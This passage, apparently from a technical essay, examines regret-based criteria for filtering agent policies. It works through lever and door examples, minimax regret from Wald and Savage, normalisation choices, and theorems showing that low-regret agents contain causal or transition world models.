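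Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic work on AI alignment takes the limit in this way, as does infra-Bayesianism, a theory from the same line of research in which an agent that can't assign exact probabilities judges a policy by its worst case. In the ordinary version with probabilities, a class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose normalised regret against the informed optimum goes to 0 in every environment as γ approaches 1. The two-lever class is learnable because the switching rule loses at most its first pull, which is worth 1 − γ. The levers with rates of 0.5 and 0.6 don't prevent learning either, because a policy that matches the Lai and Robbins bound loses only about 0.004 at γ = 0.9999. The two-door class is not learnable, because a wrong first choice loses just as much however close γ is to 1.

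Learnability is a property of a class of environments, and it barely constrains how the policies work. The family may contain a different policy for each γ, so it could consist entirely of look-up tables that get longer as γ rises. A fixed limit on policy length rules this out, as it did for growing horizons.

### When the ideal changes with the horizon

So far, good policies could stay close to the ideal at every long horizon. In other cases, the policy that does best by time t is a poor choice for every later horizon. Suppose a policy may cash in once, and cashing in at step k pays k. The ideal for horizon t is to cash in at step t, so Best(t) = t. Without a length limit, the filtered set is non-empty at every horizon, even for δ = 0, but its members keep changing. With δ = 5, the policy that cashes in at step 100 is in the set from t = 100 to t = 105 and then drops out forever. Every other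 policy also drops out forever at some point, including one that never cashes in. Allowing a gap of 10% of Best(t) keeps the step-100 policy in the set only until t = 111.

A theorem about this set at each horizon would not be vacuous, but it would describe a different group of policies each time. If there is also a length limit, there is a latest step, K, at which any policy within the limit cashes in, and the set is empty at every horizon beyond K + δ. Discounting does give a fixed ideal for each γ. With γ = 0.99, steps 99 and 100 are tied as the best times to cash in. But the best step moves later without limit as γ approaches 1.

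The situation is better if cashing in at step k pays 1 − 1/k, as with the earlier button. Then for every δ above 0, some policy stays forever, but no policy does for δ = 0. A theorem for this example could therefore let δ approach 0 but not equal 0.

Economists who compare endless growth plans have a criterion, called overtaking optimality, that avoids choosing a horizon. A policy π* is overtaking optimal if, for every rival π,

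lim inf (perf(π*,t) − perf(π,t)) ≥ 0 as t → ∞.

For any rival policy and any margin above 0, there is a time after which π* is never behind by more than that margin. Neither cash-in example has such a policy, because a policy that waits one step longer ends up permanently ahead by a fixed amount.

A regret filter can exclude an overtaking optimal policy. For example, an agent might own a business that earns 1 per step until the agent sells it. Selling at step k pays k and ends the earnings, for a total of 2k − 1. A policy that never sells has earned t by step t, so it overtakes this total after step 2k − 1. This holds for every k, so never selling is overtaking optimal. But the ideal policy for horizon t sells at step t and earns 2t − 1, so the policy that never sells has a gap of t − 1. Any fixed δ eventually excludes it, and its normalised regret approaches 1/2.

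Overtaking optimality compares a policy with one fixed rival at a time and allows the policy as long as it needs to catch up, whereas Best(t) uses a new rival at every horizon t. That rival can sacrifice all performance after t.

### Policies that know the horizon

One remedy is to tell each policy its horizon before the run starts. In the cash-in example, the short rule "cash in at the last step" is then ideal at every horizon, as is "sell at the last step" in the business example. But this changes which behaviour the filter selects, since a policy can now do well by exploiting the end of the run.

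For levers, knowing the horizon matters much less. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi compare two versions of Exp3, a randomised policy for levers whose payoffs an opponent may set in any way. If the policy is given the horizon, its regret over t steps with K levers is at most √(2tK ln K). If it isn't, the bound is 2√(tK ln K), which is larger by a factor of √2. For two levers and 10,000 steps, the bounds are about 167 and 235.

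These figures are averages. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that, when payoffs are random, knowing the horizon makes a larger difference to the risk of an unusually bad run. The probability of regret far above ln t falls exponentially for some policies that know the horizon, but such a decline is basically impossible for policies that don't.

Another way to avoid the problem is to score policies on a quantity that has a natural limit over an endless run. In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers regard the horizon as an arbitrary parameter and quote Hutter's remark that AIXI's lifespan is the only significant arbitrary choice in his model. They suggest scoring an agent by its probability of avoiding some bad state forever. In one of their examples, an insurer starts with capital of 1 and receives premiums of 0.2 per unit of time. Claims have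 an average size of 0.2 and arrive on average once every 2 units of time. The insurer has a 96% chance of never running out of money.

In a simulation by Zimmermann and colleagues, an insurer that kept its capital in cash did better at first than one that invested in shares, but it ran out of money in month 273. The insurer that invested in shares was still solvent when the simulation ended after 302 months. A filter applied early in the run would have favoured cash.

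Survival probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and converge to a limit, so a fixed δ remains meaningful at long horizons. As in the second cash-in example, Zimmermann and colleagues find that with infinitely many agents and bounded scores, for every ε > 0 some agent scores within ε of the supremum, but possibly none reaches it. Their approach suits goals of avoiding something, and they offer it as a complement to ordinary goals.

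### Regret from every point in time

All these measures add up losses from the first step. *Decision Making in Uncertain and Changing Environments* (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, 2009) defines a stricter standard, sequential ε-optimality, which compares an agent with a fixed list of experts (advisers or simply other strategies). In every period, and after every possible history, the agent's expected discounted payoff from then on must be within ε of what it would get by following any one of the experts.

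With this requirement, the 390-step table fails even at γ = 0.99. From step 391 onwards in the second environment, it earns nothing, while an expert who always pulls lever 1 earns the maximum. Discounting makes this loss small when measured from the first step, but measured from step 391 it is the entire available reward. The switching rule never loses more than one pull from any point, a loss of at most 0.01.

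Schlag and Zapechelnyuk illustrate the requirement with a weather forecaster who scores a point for each correct forecast of sun or rain. Suppose it is sunny for 10,000 days and then rains for 5,000. A forecaster who starts with sun and then predicts whichever weather has been more frequent so far will predict sun every day. This scores as many points as the best constant forecast over the whole period, so regret measured from the first day is 0. But from day 10,001 onwards, always predicting rain would score 5,000 points more, so regret measured from that day is 5,000.

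Schlag and Zapechelnyuk prove that a broad family of rules based on average past payoffs fails their requirement in this way. They solve this by giving recent payoffs more weight. The agent follows an expert with a probability proportional to how far that expert's weighted record exceeds the agent's own. An agent that forgets too slowly reacts too late when the weather changes, but a chance run of rain can mislead one that forgets too fast, even in a mostly sunny climate. With the right rate of forgetting, a sufficiently patient agent can meet the requirement for any ε above 0, though it may need to be very patient. Even with γ = 0.999999 and only two experts, they guarantee a shortfall of at most 6.5% of the largest possible difference in payoff.

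The forecaster sees what every forecast would have earned, but a policy that chooses among levers has access only to the payoff of the lever it pulls. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk extend their analysis to the lever case.

Their guarantee holds only if there are always more periods to come. If the run has a known last period, no strategy can meet the requirement when ε is less than half the payoff range. Only one forecast still counts in that period, and the weather may do anything regardless of what it did before, so the forecaster can guarantee no better than an even chance of being right, while one of the experts is certain to be right.

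## Environments in which different amounts can be achieved

In the original two-lever example, an informed policy can earn t in either environment, so a given total indicates equally good performance in both. If we add a third environment in which neither lever ever gives a reward, every policy earns 0 there, even an informed one.

This matters a lot if we judge a policy by its worst environment instead of its average, which is attractive because it requires no probabilities. With only the original two environments, the switching rule earns 10 and 9 over ten steps, so its worst case is 9, while the policy that always pulls lever 0 has a worst case of 0. Adding the third environment gives every policy a worst case of 0, so any positive threshold leaves the filtered set empty at every horizon.

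Worst-case regret is a policy's largest gap from an informed policy in any one environment. Adding the third environment doesn't change it, because every policy has a gap of 0 there. The switching rule has gaps of 0, 1 and 0, so its worst-case regret is 1. The constant policy, which always pulls lever 0, has gaps of 0, t and 0, so its worst-case regret is t. With δ = 1, the filter keeps the switching rule and discards the constant policy from the second step onwards.

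The same problem can arise when the third environment gives some reward. Suppose it gives 0.1 once if the first pull is lever 1, and nothing otherwise. Over ten steps, a policy that starts with lever 1 and switches if that fails gets totals of 9, 10 and 0.1 in the three environments. A policy that pulls lever 1 once and then only lever 0, whatever happens, gets 9, 1 and 0.1. Only the first policy learns anything, yet both have a worst-case total of 0.1, the highest possible. Their worst-case regrets differ, at 1 for the first policy and 9 for the second.

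Averages are affected less, but environments that never give any reward still shrink the average gaps. If 98 of 100 equally likely environments give no reward and the other two are the original levers, every average gap shrinks to a fiftieth. With δ = 1, the constant policy then stays in the set until t = 101, compared with t = 3 before. Normalised regret avoids this problem because the ideal performance shrinks by the same factor as the gap.

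### Wald's rule and Savage's criticism

The difference between low performance and high regret became important in statistics around 1950. Abraham Wald treated statistical problems as decisions in which someone has to choose an action without knowing the true state of the world, and a loss function specifies how bad each action is in each state. Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011) recounts that in 1939 Wald suggested it was reasonable, without probabilities for the states, to use the minimax rule, which is to choose the rule whose largest expected loss is smallest. Wald later described the problem as a game against Nature. He admitted that Nature could hardly be said to want the statistician to lose, but thought it not unreasonable to act as if it did.

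The rule's recommendations depend on what counts as a loss. Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's 1950 book the following year, wrote I(a,s) for the income from action a in state s and defined the loss as

L(a,s) = maxₐ′ I(a′,s) − I(a,s),

which is the regret in that state. Savage credited the rule to Wald, but criticised him for failing to distinguish this loss from negative income, −I(a,s). The two are equal only if the best possible income is 0 in every state. With the levers, minimising the largest negative income means maximising worst-case performance, which the barren environment makes useless. Minimising the largest loss means minimising worst-case regret. Giocoli notes that Savage adopted the word "regret" only half-heartedly in his 1954 book.

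Savage called the negative-income version "ultra-pessimistic" and objected that it could make any amount of evidence irrelevant. Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* describes a medical decision in which this happens. A planner knows the success rate of the current treatment but not that of a new one, and can use the results of a trial to choose between them.

Suppose the current treatment works half the time, and the new one's success rate, β, could be anything from 0 to 1. Under a very cautious rule, the planner adopts the new treatment only if it works for all ten patients in a trial. This happens with probability β¹⁰, so the expected success rate is 0.5 + (β − 0.5)β¹⁰. When β is a little below 0.5, there is a tiny chance that the planner adopts a slightly worse treatment, which lowers the expected success rate to 0.49998 at worst. Never adopting the new treatment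 guarantees 0.5, so a planner who maximises the worst-case expected success rate never adopts it, however large the trial and however good the results.

Regret also counts what the planner loses by refusing a better treatment. If the new treatment always works, refusing it gives a regret of 0.5. The cautious rule has a worst-case regret of about 0.28, much better than ignoring the trial. According to Manski, the rule with the smallest worst-case regret is close to one that adopts the new treatment whenever its success rate in the trial is higher than the current treatment's known rate.

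Minimising worst-case regret can also lead the planner to ignore the trial, though. Manski cites a 2009 result by Jörg Stoye showing that this can happen when patients differ in some continuous characteristic, such as exact blood pressure, and the planner assumes nothing about how different patients' responses are related. This is less absurd than in the first case, because results from a finite number of patients then provide no information about almost everyone else.

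Savage moved away from minimax rules and came to think that an individual should assign personal probabilities to the possible states and maximise expected utility. By 1961 he was describing the minimax theory of statistics as an acknowledged failure. Altair's suggestion to weight environments by probability is closer to this later view.

### Choosing environments for training

Worst-case regret has become a common objective in machine learning, particularly when a program chooses the environments in which a policy trains. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) describes this approach, called unsupervised environment design, and cites Dennis and colleagues (2020). The aim is to present useful environments at each stage of training so that the final policy performs well in a wide range of them.

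The levers show why such a program should look for high regret instead of low reward. If it looks for the environment where the policy gets the least reward, it can always choose the barren one, where the policy has nothing to learn. It avoids that environment when it maximizes regret, as long as the policy could get more reward than it does in some other environment. For a policy that always pulls lever 0, it chooses the second environment, where the policy can gain by trying the other lever.

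Rigter and colleagues extend the idea to training without rewards. Their system explores many environments to learn a world model and only afterwards receives a task. Under some assumptions, including that one can find the best policy according to the model, they prove that the regret on any later task is at most

4γ/(1 − γ)² × the model's expected prediction error,

where γ is the discount factor and an exploration policy measures the error by seeking out situations the model predicts badly. The prediction error lies between 0 and 1. If rewards are also between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 39,600. Regret can't exceed 100 in that case, so the bound is informative only for errors below about 0.0025.

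The bound can still help in choosing which environments to explore. WAKER, Rigter and colleagues' method, mostly collects data where it estimates the model's error to be largest. In their experiments, the resulting policies were more robust than those from several other methods and did better in environments outside the training range. A world in which nothing happens is easy to predict, so a program that selects for prediction error should soon stop choosing it.

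Selecting for regret can still stall training if some of the regret is unavoidable. Suppose the environment class contains the two original lever environments and the two earlier door environments, where one door leads to a reward at every step and the other to nothing. The policy can tell from the first observation whether it faces levers or doors. Over ten steps, no policy can guarantee a regret below 5 with the doors, and choosing a door by coin toss gives a regret of exactly 5 in both door environments. A policy that alternates between the levers also has a regret of 5 in each lever environment.

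Learning to use the levers properly would reduce the policy's regret with them from 5 to 1, but its worst-case regret would still be 5 because of the doors. Once the policy does even slightly better with the levers than it does by alternating, a program that selects for the largest regret will always choose the doors, where further training can't help.

The same problem affects a filter based on worst-case regret. It excludes every policy if δ is below 5, but keeps the policy that alternates between levers if δ is 5. Filtering by average regret relative to the best feasible policy works better, because the unavoidable loss with the doors cancels out. If all four environments are equally likely, the alternating policy's average regret is 2.25 higher than the best feasible policy's, so a δ of 1 excludes it.

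### Differences, ratios and ranges

So far, we have mostly measured regret as a difference, which can be misleading when the best achievable performance varies widely between environments. Suppose the best policy in a difficult environment succeeds with a probability of only 0.001. A policy that always fails then has a regret of 0.001, which is within a limit of 0.01. If we divide the difference by the best policy's success probability, the failing policy's regret is 1, the maximum, and the same limit excludes it. Some theorems about inferring world models from performance therefore use this normalised regret.

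In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Decision Making*, Monderer and Tennenholtz use the competitive ratio. For each action, they divide the best possible payoff in each state by the action's payoff in that state, and then look for the action whose largest ratio is smallest. An action whose largest ratio is 2 guarantees at least half of the best possible payoff in every state. They describe worst-case regret as the additive variant of this criterion.

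A third form divides the difference by the range between the best and worst possible payoffs. If M is the best payoff in an environment, m the worst and u the policy's payoff, the three forms behave as follows:

| Form | Formula | After adding the same constant to all payoffs | After multiplying all payoffs by k > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | M − u | Same | k times as large |
| Ratio | 1 − u/M | Usually different | Same |
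| Range | (M − u)/(M − m) | Same | Same |

Adding a constant to all payoffs can make the ratio form useless. If we add 1 in the difficult environment, the best policy scores 1.001 and the failing policy scores 1. The failing policy's normalised regret drops to about 0.001, so it passes a limit of 0.01, although its behaviour has not changed. Ratios are therefore suitable only if zero has a definite meaning, as it does for a probability of success.

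Differences require a fixed unit. A gap of 0.5 dollars is a gap of 50 cents, so δ has to change with the unit. If each environment can have its own unit, a single δ for all of them has no clear meaning.

The range form avoids both problems, but it also depends on the worst policy. In the second lever environment, the switching rule earns 9 out of 10 over ten steps and the worst policy earns 0, so the switching rule's regret is 0.1. If we allow a policy that damages the machine and ends with a total of −90, the switching rule's regret falls to 0.01, even though it still earns 9.

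The range form also magnifies trivial differences. If the worst policy succeeds with probability 0.999 and the best with probability 1, the worst still has a range regret of 1. This is inappropriate when the aim is to limit harm or lost reward, but may be more appropriate when the aim is to infer structure, since a task can test an ability well even when little depends on the result.

Ratios and ranges both need a convention for the barren environment, where they become 0/0. Monderer and Tennenholtz avoid the problem by assuming that all payoffs are positive. Another option is to state the ratio requirement as u ≥ (1 − δ)M, which every policy meets when nothing can be earned.

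It also matters whether we divide before or after averaging. Suppose the difficult environment is as likely as an easy one in which the best policy succeeds with probability 0.999. A policy that is ideal in the easy environment but always fails in the difficult one averages 0.4995, while the ideal average is 0.5. Its normalised regret is 0.001, which is within a limit of 0.01. If we normalise in each environment first, the policy's regrets are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. We therefore have to normalise before averaging to rule out policies that fail in difficult environments.

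A policy may need more information to keep its regret low than to guarantee a payoff. Monderer and Tennenholtz study an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly without knowing the payoffs beforehand or how Nature chooses the states. If the agent learns the state after each action, a randomised policy can achieve the best guaranteed ratio at almost every stage, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. If the agent observes only its own payoffs, no policy can do this. Even a deterministic policy that observes only its payoffs can succeed when the goal is worst-case payoff. An agent that receives a payoff of 2 knows that it got at least 2, but not whether it could have got 20. In Altair's filter, whoever evaluates the policies calculates the ideal performance, so the policies don't need that information.

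### How an extra policy can change the result

Regret compares a policy with what other policies could have achieved, so the result may depend on which other policies are available. Manski reports that Chernoff raised this as an objection to minimax regret in 1954. Suppose policies P and Q are the only ones available at first, and R is added later:

| Policy | Payoff in environment 1 | Payoff in environment 2 | Worst-case regret without R | Worst-case regret with R |
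|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Q | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| R | 0 | 7 | – | 6 |

Without R, the best payoff in environment 2 is 4, so P falls short by 2. With R, the best payoff is 7, so P falls short by 5. A filter with δ = 3 keeps P at first but drops it after R is added, although P's payoffs haven't changed. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret also changes from P to Q, even though R has the largest regret of the three.

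This violates a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option not change the choice between the existing ones unless the new option is chosen. Ratios and ranges don't solve the problem. For example, P and Q both have a competitive ratio of 2 without R, but adding R raises the ratio for P to 3.5 and leaves the ratio for Q at 2.

For Altair's filter, this matters most if the length limit n determines which policies count towards the ideal. Suppose P and Q are within the original limit and R is too long. Normally, raising n can only add policies to the filtered set. But if we recalculate the best payoff in each environment from the policies within the limit, raising n far enough to include R removes P. A theorem about what happens as n changes would then mix the effect of admitting longer policies with the effect of holding shorter ones to a stricter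 standard.

Savage had already defended minimax regret against this kind of objection. He thought the rule was most useful for a group whose members disagree about which state is likely. Giocoli explains that the rule then serves as a compromise that minimizes the most any member has to give up, judged by that member's own opinion. A new option that appeals to some members can reasonably change the compromise even if the group doesn't choose it. In the example, someone convinced that environment 2 is the real one gives up 2 by accepting P if R isn't available, and 5 if it is.

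Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, interprets these violations, where adding an option that a person doesn't choose changes their choice among the others, as a sign of ambiguity. Ambiguity roughly means that the person has no definite probabilities for the states. This fits the example, because the reversal disappears if we assign fixed probabilities and compare averages. With equal probabilities, P averages 4 and Q averages 3.5, whether or not R is available. Adding a policy can raise the ideal average, but this increases every gap by the same amount, so it can't reverse a ranking.

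These replies are more convincing when a group is looking for a compromise than when a filter is meant to reveal how policies work. Adding R to a list doesn't change the structure of P. For the filter, the simplest solution is to fix the set of policies used to calculate the ideal before changing n or δ. Best(t) already does this, since it includes policies of every length.

The available policies can also change during a run with several steps. Suppose the first action makes R impossible, leaves P and Q available, and reveals nothing about the environment. Q has the smallest worst-case regret before this action, but P has the smallest afterwards if we no longer count R. Someone who recalculates regret at each step would therefore plan to follow Q and then switch to P without having learned anything. To avoid this, they have to keep comparing with R even after it becomes impossible. Altair's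 filter avoids the problem if it judges whole runs against a fixed ideal.

### Measures that need only a ranking

All these forms of regret require numerical payoffs. Altair would prefer to assume only an ordering of the environment's states, since this is all his definition of optimisation requires. With an ordering, we can still measure how unlikely it would be to do equally well by chance.

Yudkowsky (2008) proposes such a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires an ordering of the possible outcomes and a way to measure the size of a set of outcomes, such as counting them or assigning them probabilities. We find the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The optimisation power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by that share. An outcome in the best half scores at least 1 bit, and one in the best millionth scores at least about 20.

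If we also have a utility function, Yudkowsky suggests rating a whole plan by how rare its expected utility is among all possible plans. For the original two levers, we can compare a policy's average performance with that of pulling levers at random. The random first pull has to be the same in both environments, because no policy could yet tell them apart. The remaining t − 1 random pulls are independent in each environment.

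The highest performance, t − 1/2, requires all 2(t − 1) later pulls to be correct. The probability of this is 1/2²ᵗ⁻², so the largest possible optimisation power is

log₂(2²ᵗ⁻²) = 2t − 2 bits.

This is 4 bits at three steps, which agrees with the earlier count of 8 ideal rules out of 128, and 18 bits at ten steps. No policy can therefore reach a required optimisation power of 20 bits at ten steps, just as none can reach a required reward of 11.

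A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked how the calculation should change if some desirable outcomes are impossible. Another objected that the measure seemed to depend mainly on the size of the problem. Both concerns apply here, because the ceiling depends only on the number of pulls.

A fixed requirement in bits has an advantage over a fixed requirement for total reward. A policy that ignores its observations always performs exactly as well as the average random policy, so its optimisation power stays below 1 bit at every horizon and it can never meet a requirement of 10 bits. But for policies that learn a little, such a requirement still becomes easier as the horizon grows. Meeting it takes perfect play after the first pull at t = 6, but only about 1,070 correct pulls out of 2,000 (53.5%) at t = 1,001.

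We could instead permit a fixed gap from the ceiling, in bits, which would make the filter stricter as the run gets longer. One wrong pull after the first adds log₂(2t − 1) bits to the gap, which is about 4.2 bits at ten steps and 11 at a thousand. A permitted gap of 5 bits allows one of these mistakes up to t = 16 and none after that, even though the mistake always lowers average reward by 1/2.

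The number of bits also depends on what counts as chance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposals, uses a default distribution, which can describe what happens if nobody acts or if someone takes a default action. If the default is always to pull lever 0, earning the maximum in the first environment counts for 0 bits because the default already earns it, while earning anything in the second counts for infinitely many bits because the default never earns anything there. Using random pulls as the baseline avoids this, but that choice doesn't follow from the ordering.

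The calculation of 2t − 2 bits also averages payoffs across environments, so it uses more than the order of the outcomes. We can use only the order if we rank the outcomes in each environment separately. The maximum is then t bits in each of the two lever environments. At ten steps, the switching rule gets 10 bits in the first and about 6.5 in the second, where it makes one mistake. The constant policy gets 10 and 0. These numbers stay the same under any change to the payoffs that preserves the order of the outcomes, such as adding a constant or rescaling. But we still have to decide how to combine the bits from different environments.

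In the barren environment, all outcomes are equally good, so every policy achieves 0 bits. If we judge policies by their worst environment, any positive requirement in bits again excludes every policy. We can still compare policies by how far they fall short of the maximum achievable in each environment. The largest shortfall is about 3.5 bits for the switching rule and 10 bits for the constant policy, whether or not we include the barren environment.

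## Theorems that infer structure from regret

Nobody can prove Altair's theorem until someone defines struct, but several researchers have proved similar theorems with conclusions that are easier to define. Most of these theorems show that if a policy has low regret, its behaviour or memory contains information about the environment. Such a theorem is vacuous if no policy has regret that low, so the choice of ideal policy matters here as much as it does for Altair's filter.

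### A causal model from known changes

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision in an environment of interacting variables. A causal model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it predicts what will happen when someone changes a variable. Past observations alone may not be enough to predict this.

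The interference consists of local interventions, which set a variable to a fixed value or change it by a rule that ignores the other variables. Interventions can also be mixed, with each happening with some probability. For every such mixture, the agent must provide a policy whose expected utility is within δ of the highest possible under that mixture. The agent knows which mixture applies, so using the best policy for each one would meet the requirement even for δ = 0.

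The proof infers probabilities from the point at which an agent changes its choice. Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers once, and a hidden switch determines which lever pays 1. The switch favours lever 0 with probability 0.8. With probability q, an intervention then sets the switch to favour lever 1, and otherwise it leaves the switch alone, so lever 0 pays with probability 0.8(1 − q). An optimal agent changes from lever 0 to lever 1 when this probability falls to 1/2, at q = 0.375. From that value of q alone, an observer can calculate the original probability as 1/(2(1 − q)) = 0.8. If the agent's regret may be as large as δ = 0.1, it may change levers anywhere from q = 0.3125 to q = 0.4375, so the estimate can be anything from 0.73 to 0.89.

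Interventions also reveal the direction of causation. If two variables always have the same value, observing them can't show whether the first influences the second or the reverse. But if forcing the first to change also changes the best bet about the second, the first must influence the second.

Richens and Everitt prove that policies with low regret under all these changes determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and the model may omit weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all environments of this kind, except finely tuned ones, such as one in which a variable affects only how widely payoffs vary, not their average. The theorem also requires that the agent's decision not affect the environment variables on which utility depends. This restriction is more serious because it excludes mazes and most other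 tasks with several steps.

### A transition model from many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) allows actions to change the environment but considers only one environment at a time. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy for it. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. Each sub-goal requires a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

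For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the maximum any policy can reach. This limits the agent's normalised regret on its worst goal to δ. Because there is only one environment, an informed policy has no information that the agent's policy couldn't also have built in, so the informed optimum is attainable. The agent's policy may start with all the knowledge it needs, so it doesn't have to learn anything during the run.

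Let P be the probability that a particular action in one state leads to a particular other state. Richens and colleagues prove that one can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. Estimates for all the transitions together form a world model, in the sense that one could use them to simulate the environment.

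The proof offers the agent a series of either-or goals. Each goal requires the agent to attempt the transition a fixed number of times, returning to the starting state after each attempt. The agent also has to commit itself with its very first action:

1. One first action commits it to at most k successes.
2. Another first action commits it to more than k successes.

After the agent commits to an outcome, the best it can do is complete the attempts, and chance determines the number of successes. The outcome it chooses with its first action is therefore the more likely one, or nearly as likely as the other. As k increases, "at most k" becomes the better choice, and the value of k at which the agent changes its first action shows roughly how many successes to expect.

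A depth of 101 allows 50 attempts. If P = 0.5, the probability of at most 24 successes is 0.444, and the probability of at most 25 is 0.556. An optimal agent therefore switches at k = 25, which gives the estimate 25/50 = 0.5. An agent with δ = 0.1 may choose the less likely branch only if its probability is at least 0.474. No value of k satisfies this condition, so this agent must also switch at 25. The general bound of 0.075 is quite loose here.

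Transition probabilities can be recovered accurately even from a poor agent if it can pursue long enough goals. With δ = 0.9, the same error bound of 0.075 requires a goal depth of n = 901. Rare transitions are harder to recover. For P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the permitted error is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent may behave as though the transition never happens.

### Why a fixed success rate would not work

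If the theorem instead required a success probability of at least 0.9 on every goal, one goal might be to make a transition with probability 0.5 succeed ten times in a row. The maximum success probability for this goal is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001, so even an optimal agent would fail the requirement and the theorem would apply to no agent. Under the actual requirement with δ = 0.1, an agent needs to reach only 90% of that maximum.

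Lowering the fixed threshold to 0.0009 would let the optimal agent pass on this goal, but the threshold would then barely constrain behaviour on others. If the branches of an either-or goal have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, an agent could choose the worse branch and still pass easily. Some goals are impossible, and on these any positive threshold would exclude every agent, whereas every agent meets the actual requirement.

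A fixed threshold can work if it is applied only to the either-or goals. The probabilities of each goal's two branches sum to 1, so the maximum success probability is at least 1/2. Requiring a success probability of at least 0.474 on each of these goals would support the same estimates as δ = 0.1. But this works only because the designer of the goals knows the lowest maximum success probability among them. A threshold of 0.9 would exclude the optimal agent here too, since it succeeds with probability 0.556 at k = 25.

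### Short goals and imperfect agents

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove that this is a real limit for myopic agents, which care only about what happens immediately after their first action. Even an optimal myopic agent's choices may be consistent with any transition probability from 0 to 1. If one action reaches the desired state with probability 0.6 and another with 0.5, the agent chooses the first, but it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1. Repeated attempts overcome this problem because we can then compare the transition with a count of successes.

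The experiments test agents trained on records of random behaviour in generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. At every amount of training and every goal depth tested, the agent had the worst possible regret, 1, on some goals. This violates the theorem's premise, so the theorem implies nothing about these agents. But their average regret was low, and a simplified version of the method recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error. As the agents became able to handle deeper goals, that error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem's bound does. The result suggests that the worst-case requirement is stricter than necessary, but the environments are small, so it doesn't establish that the method would work on large systems.

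### Random choices and average regret

The proof also relies on the agent choosing deterministically. Suppose a policy tosses a fair coin to choose between the branches and then pursues the chosen one as well as possible. It succeeds with probability 1/2 for every k. Since the maximum success probability is at most 1, the policy's normalised regret on these goals is at most 1/2, even though its first action reveals nothing about the transition.

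*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to randomised policies. It requires δ to be below 1/2, which excludes the coin toss whenever one branch is certain enough. The guarantee is weaker for the same depth. With 50 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.12 instead of 0.075. The paper also proves a version that requires competence on far fewer goals, each offering a choice between only two sequences. Its error shrinks as (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

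Nayebi replaces the worst-case requirement with a limit on average normalised regret across the either-or goals. The main step is a lemma about a single choice between two actions, L and R, which succeed with probabilities u_L and u_R. Let w be the probability that the policy chooses the worse action. Its success probability is then the higher of the two values minus w times their difference, so its normalised regret is

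δ = w × |u_L − u_R| / max(u_L, u_R).

For an either-or goal, the two success probabilities add up to 1, so we can write them as 1/2 + m and 1/2 − m, where m is the margin. The formula becomes

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, a regret of 0.1 means that the policy makes the wrong choice 15% of the time. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, the same regret means it is wrong 55% of the time. With 0.51 and 0.49, a policy that is always wrong has a regret of only 0.04. We can therefore infer what a policy favours from its regret only when the two probabilities are far enough apart, and Nayebi uses the lemma only for goals whose margin exceeds some value γ.

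With γ = 1/4 and N attempts per goal, the resulting bound on the average error of the estimated transition probabilities is

√3/√N + 1.5 × (average regret) + a term of order 1/N.

For 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.04, the first two terms add up to about 0.077. Longer goals reduce the first and third terms but leave the second unchanged. In contrast, the worst-case bound of Richens and colleagues shrinks to 0 as goals get longer, for any δ below 1.

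The difference is a real drawback of using averages, because an agent can have a low average regret and still be completely ignorant of a small part of the environment. Suppose that an agent behaves optimally on the goals for 92% of transitions and tosses a coin on those for the other 8%, which never happen. The coin toss has a regret of 1/2 on those goals, so the average regret is 0.04. Nayebi's method then estimates a probability of 0.5 for each of the impossible transitions. These errors alone contribute 0.04 to the average error, however many attempts each goal involves.

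Nayebi's definition of regret divides by the best possible success probability, so it excludes goals for which that probability is 0. This doesn't affect the either-or goals, since one branch always has a probability of at least 1/2. It would matter for an average over all goals, because counting impossible goals as zero regret would lower a policy's average regret. An optimal policy meets the requirement, as it does in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, but so do agents that fail badly on a few goals.

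When the agent observes only part of the environment's state, low regret no longer determines the transition probabilities, because environments with different hidden workings can produce the same observations. Nayebi's conclusions in this setting are about memory. The agent bets on the outcomes of tests, each of which specifies some future actions and a set of possible observations.

For example, with the original two levers, one test is whether pulling lever 0 at the second step will give a reward. Suppose a policy pulls lever 0 first and ends up in the same memory state whether or not it receives a reward. It must then bet on success with the same probability q in both cases. It is wrong with probability 1 − q in one case and q in the other, so its average regret is 1/2. Any policy whose average regret is below 1/2 must therefore remember something about the first result. The switching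 rule can do this with its one bit of memory.

Even exact transition probabilities don't answer every question about causes. Nayebi gives an example, restated here with levers. In one environment, a hidden coin toss at each step determines whether both levers pay or neither does. In another, the toss determines which one pays. Each lever pays half the time in both environments. If lever 0 has just paid, lever 1 would also have paid in the first environment, but not in the second. Pulling one lever at a time gives no evidence about this difference, so no regret bound can imply that a policy represents it.

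### When the environment is hidden

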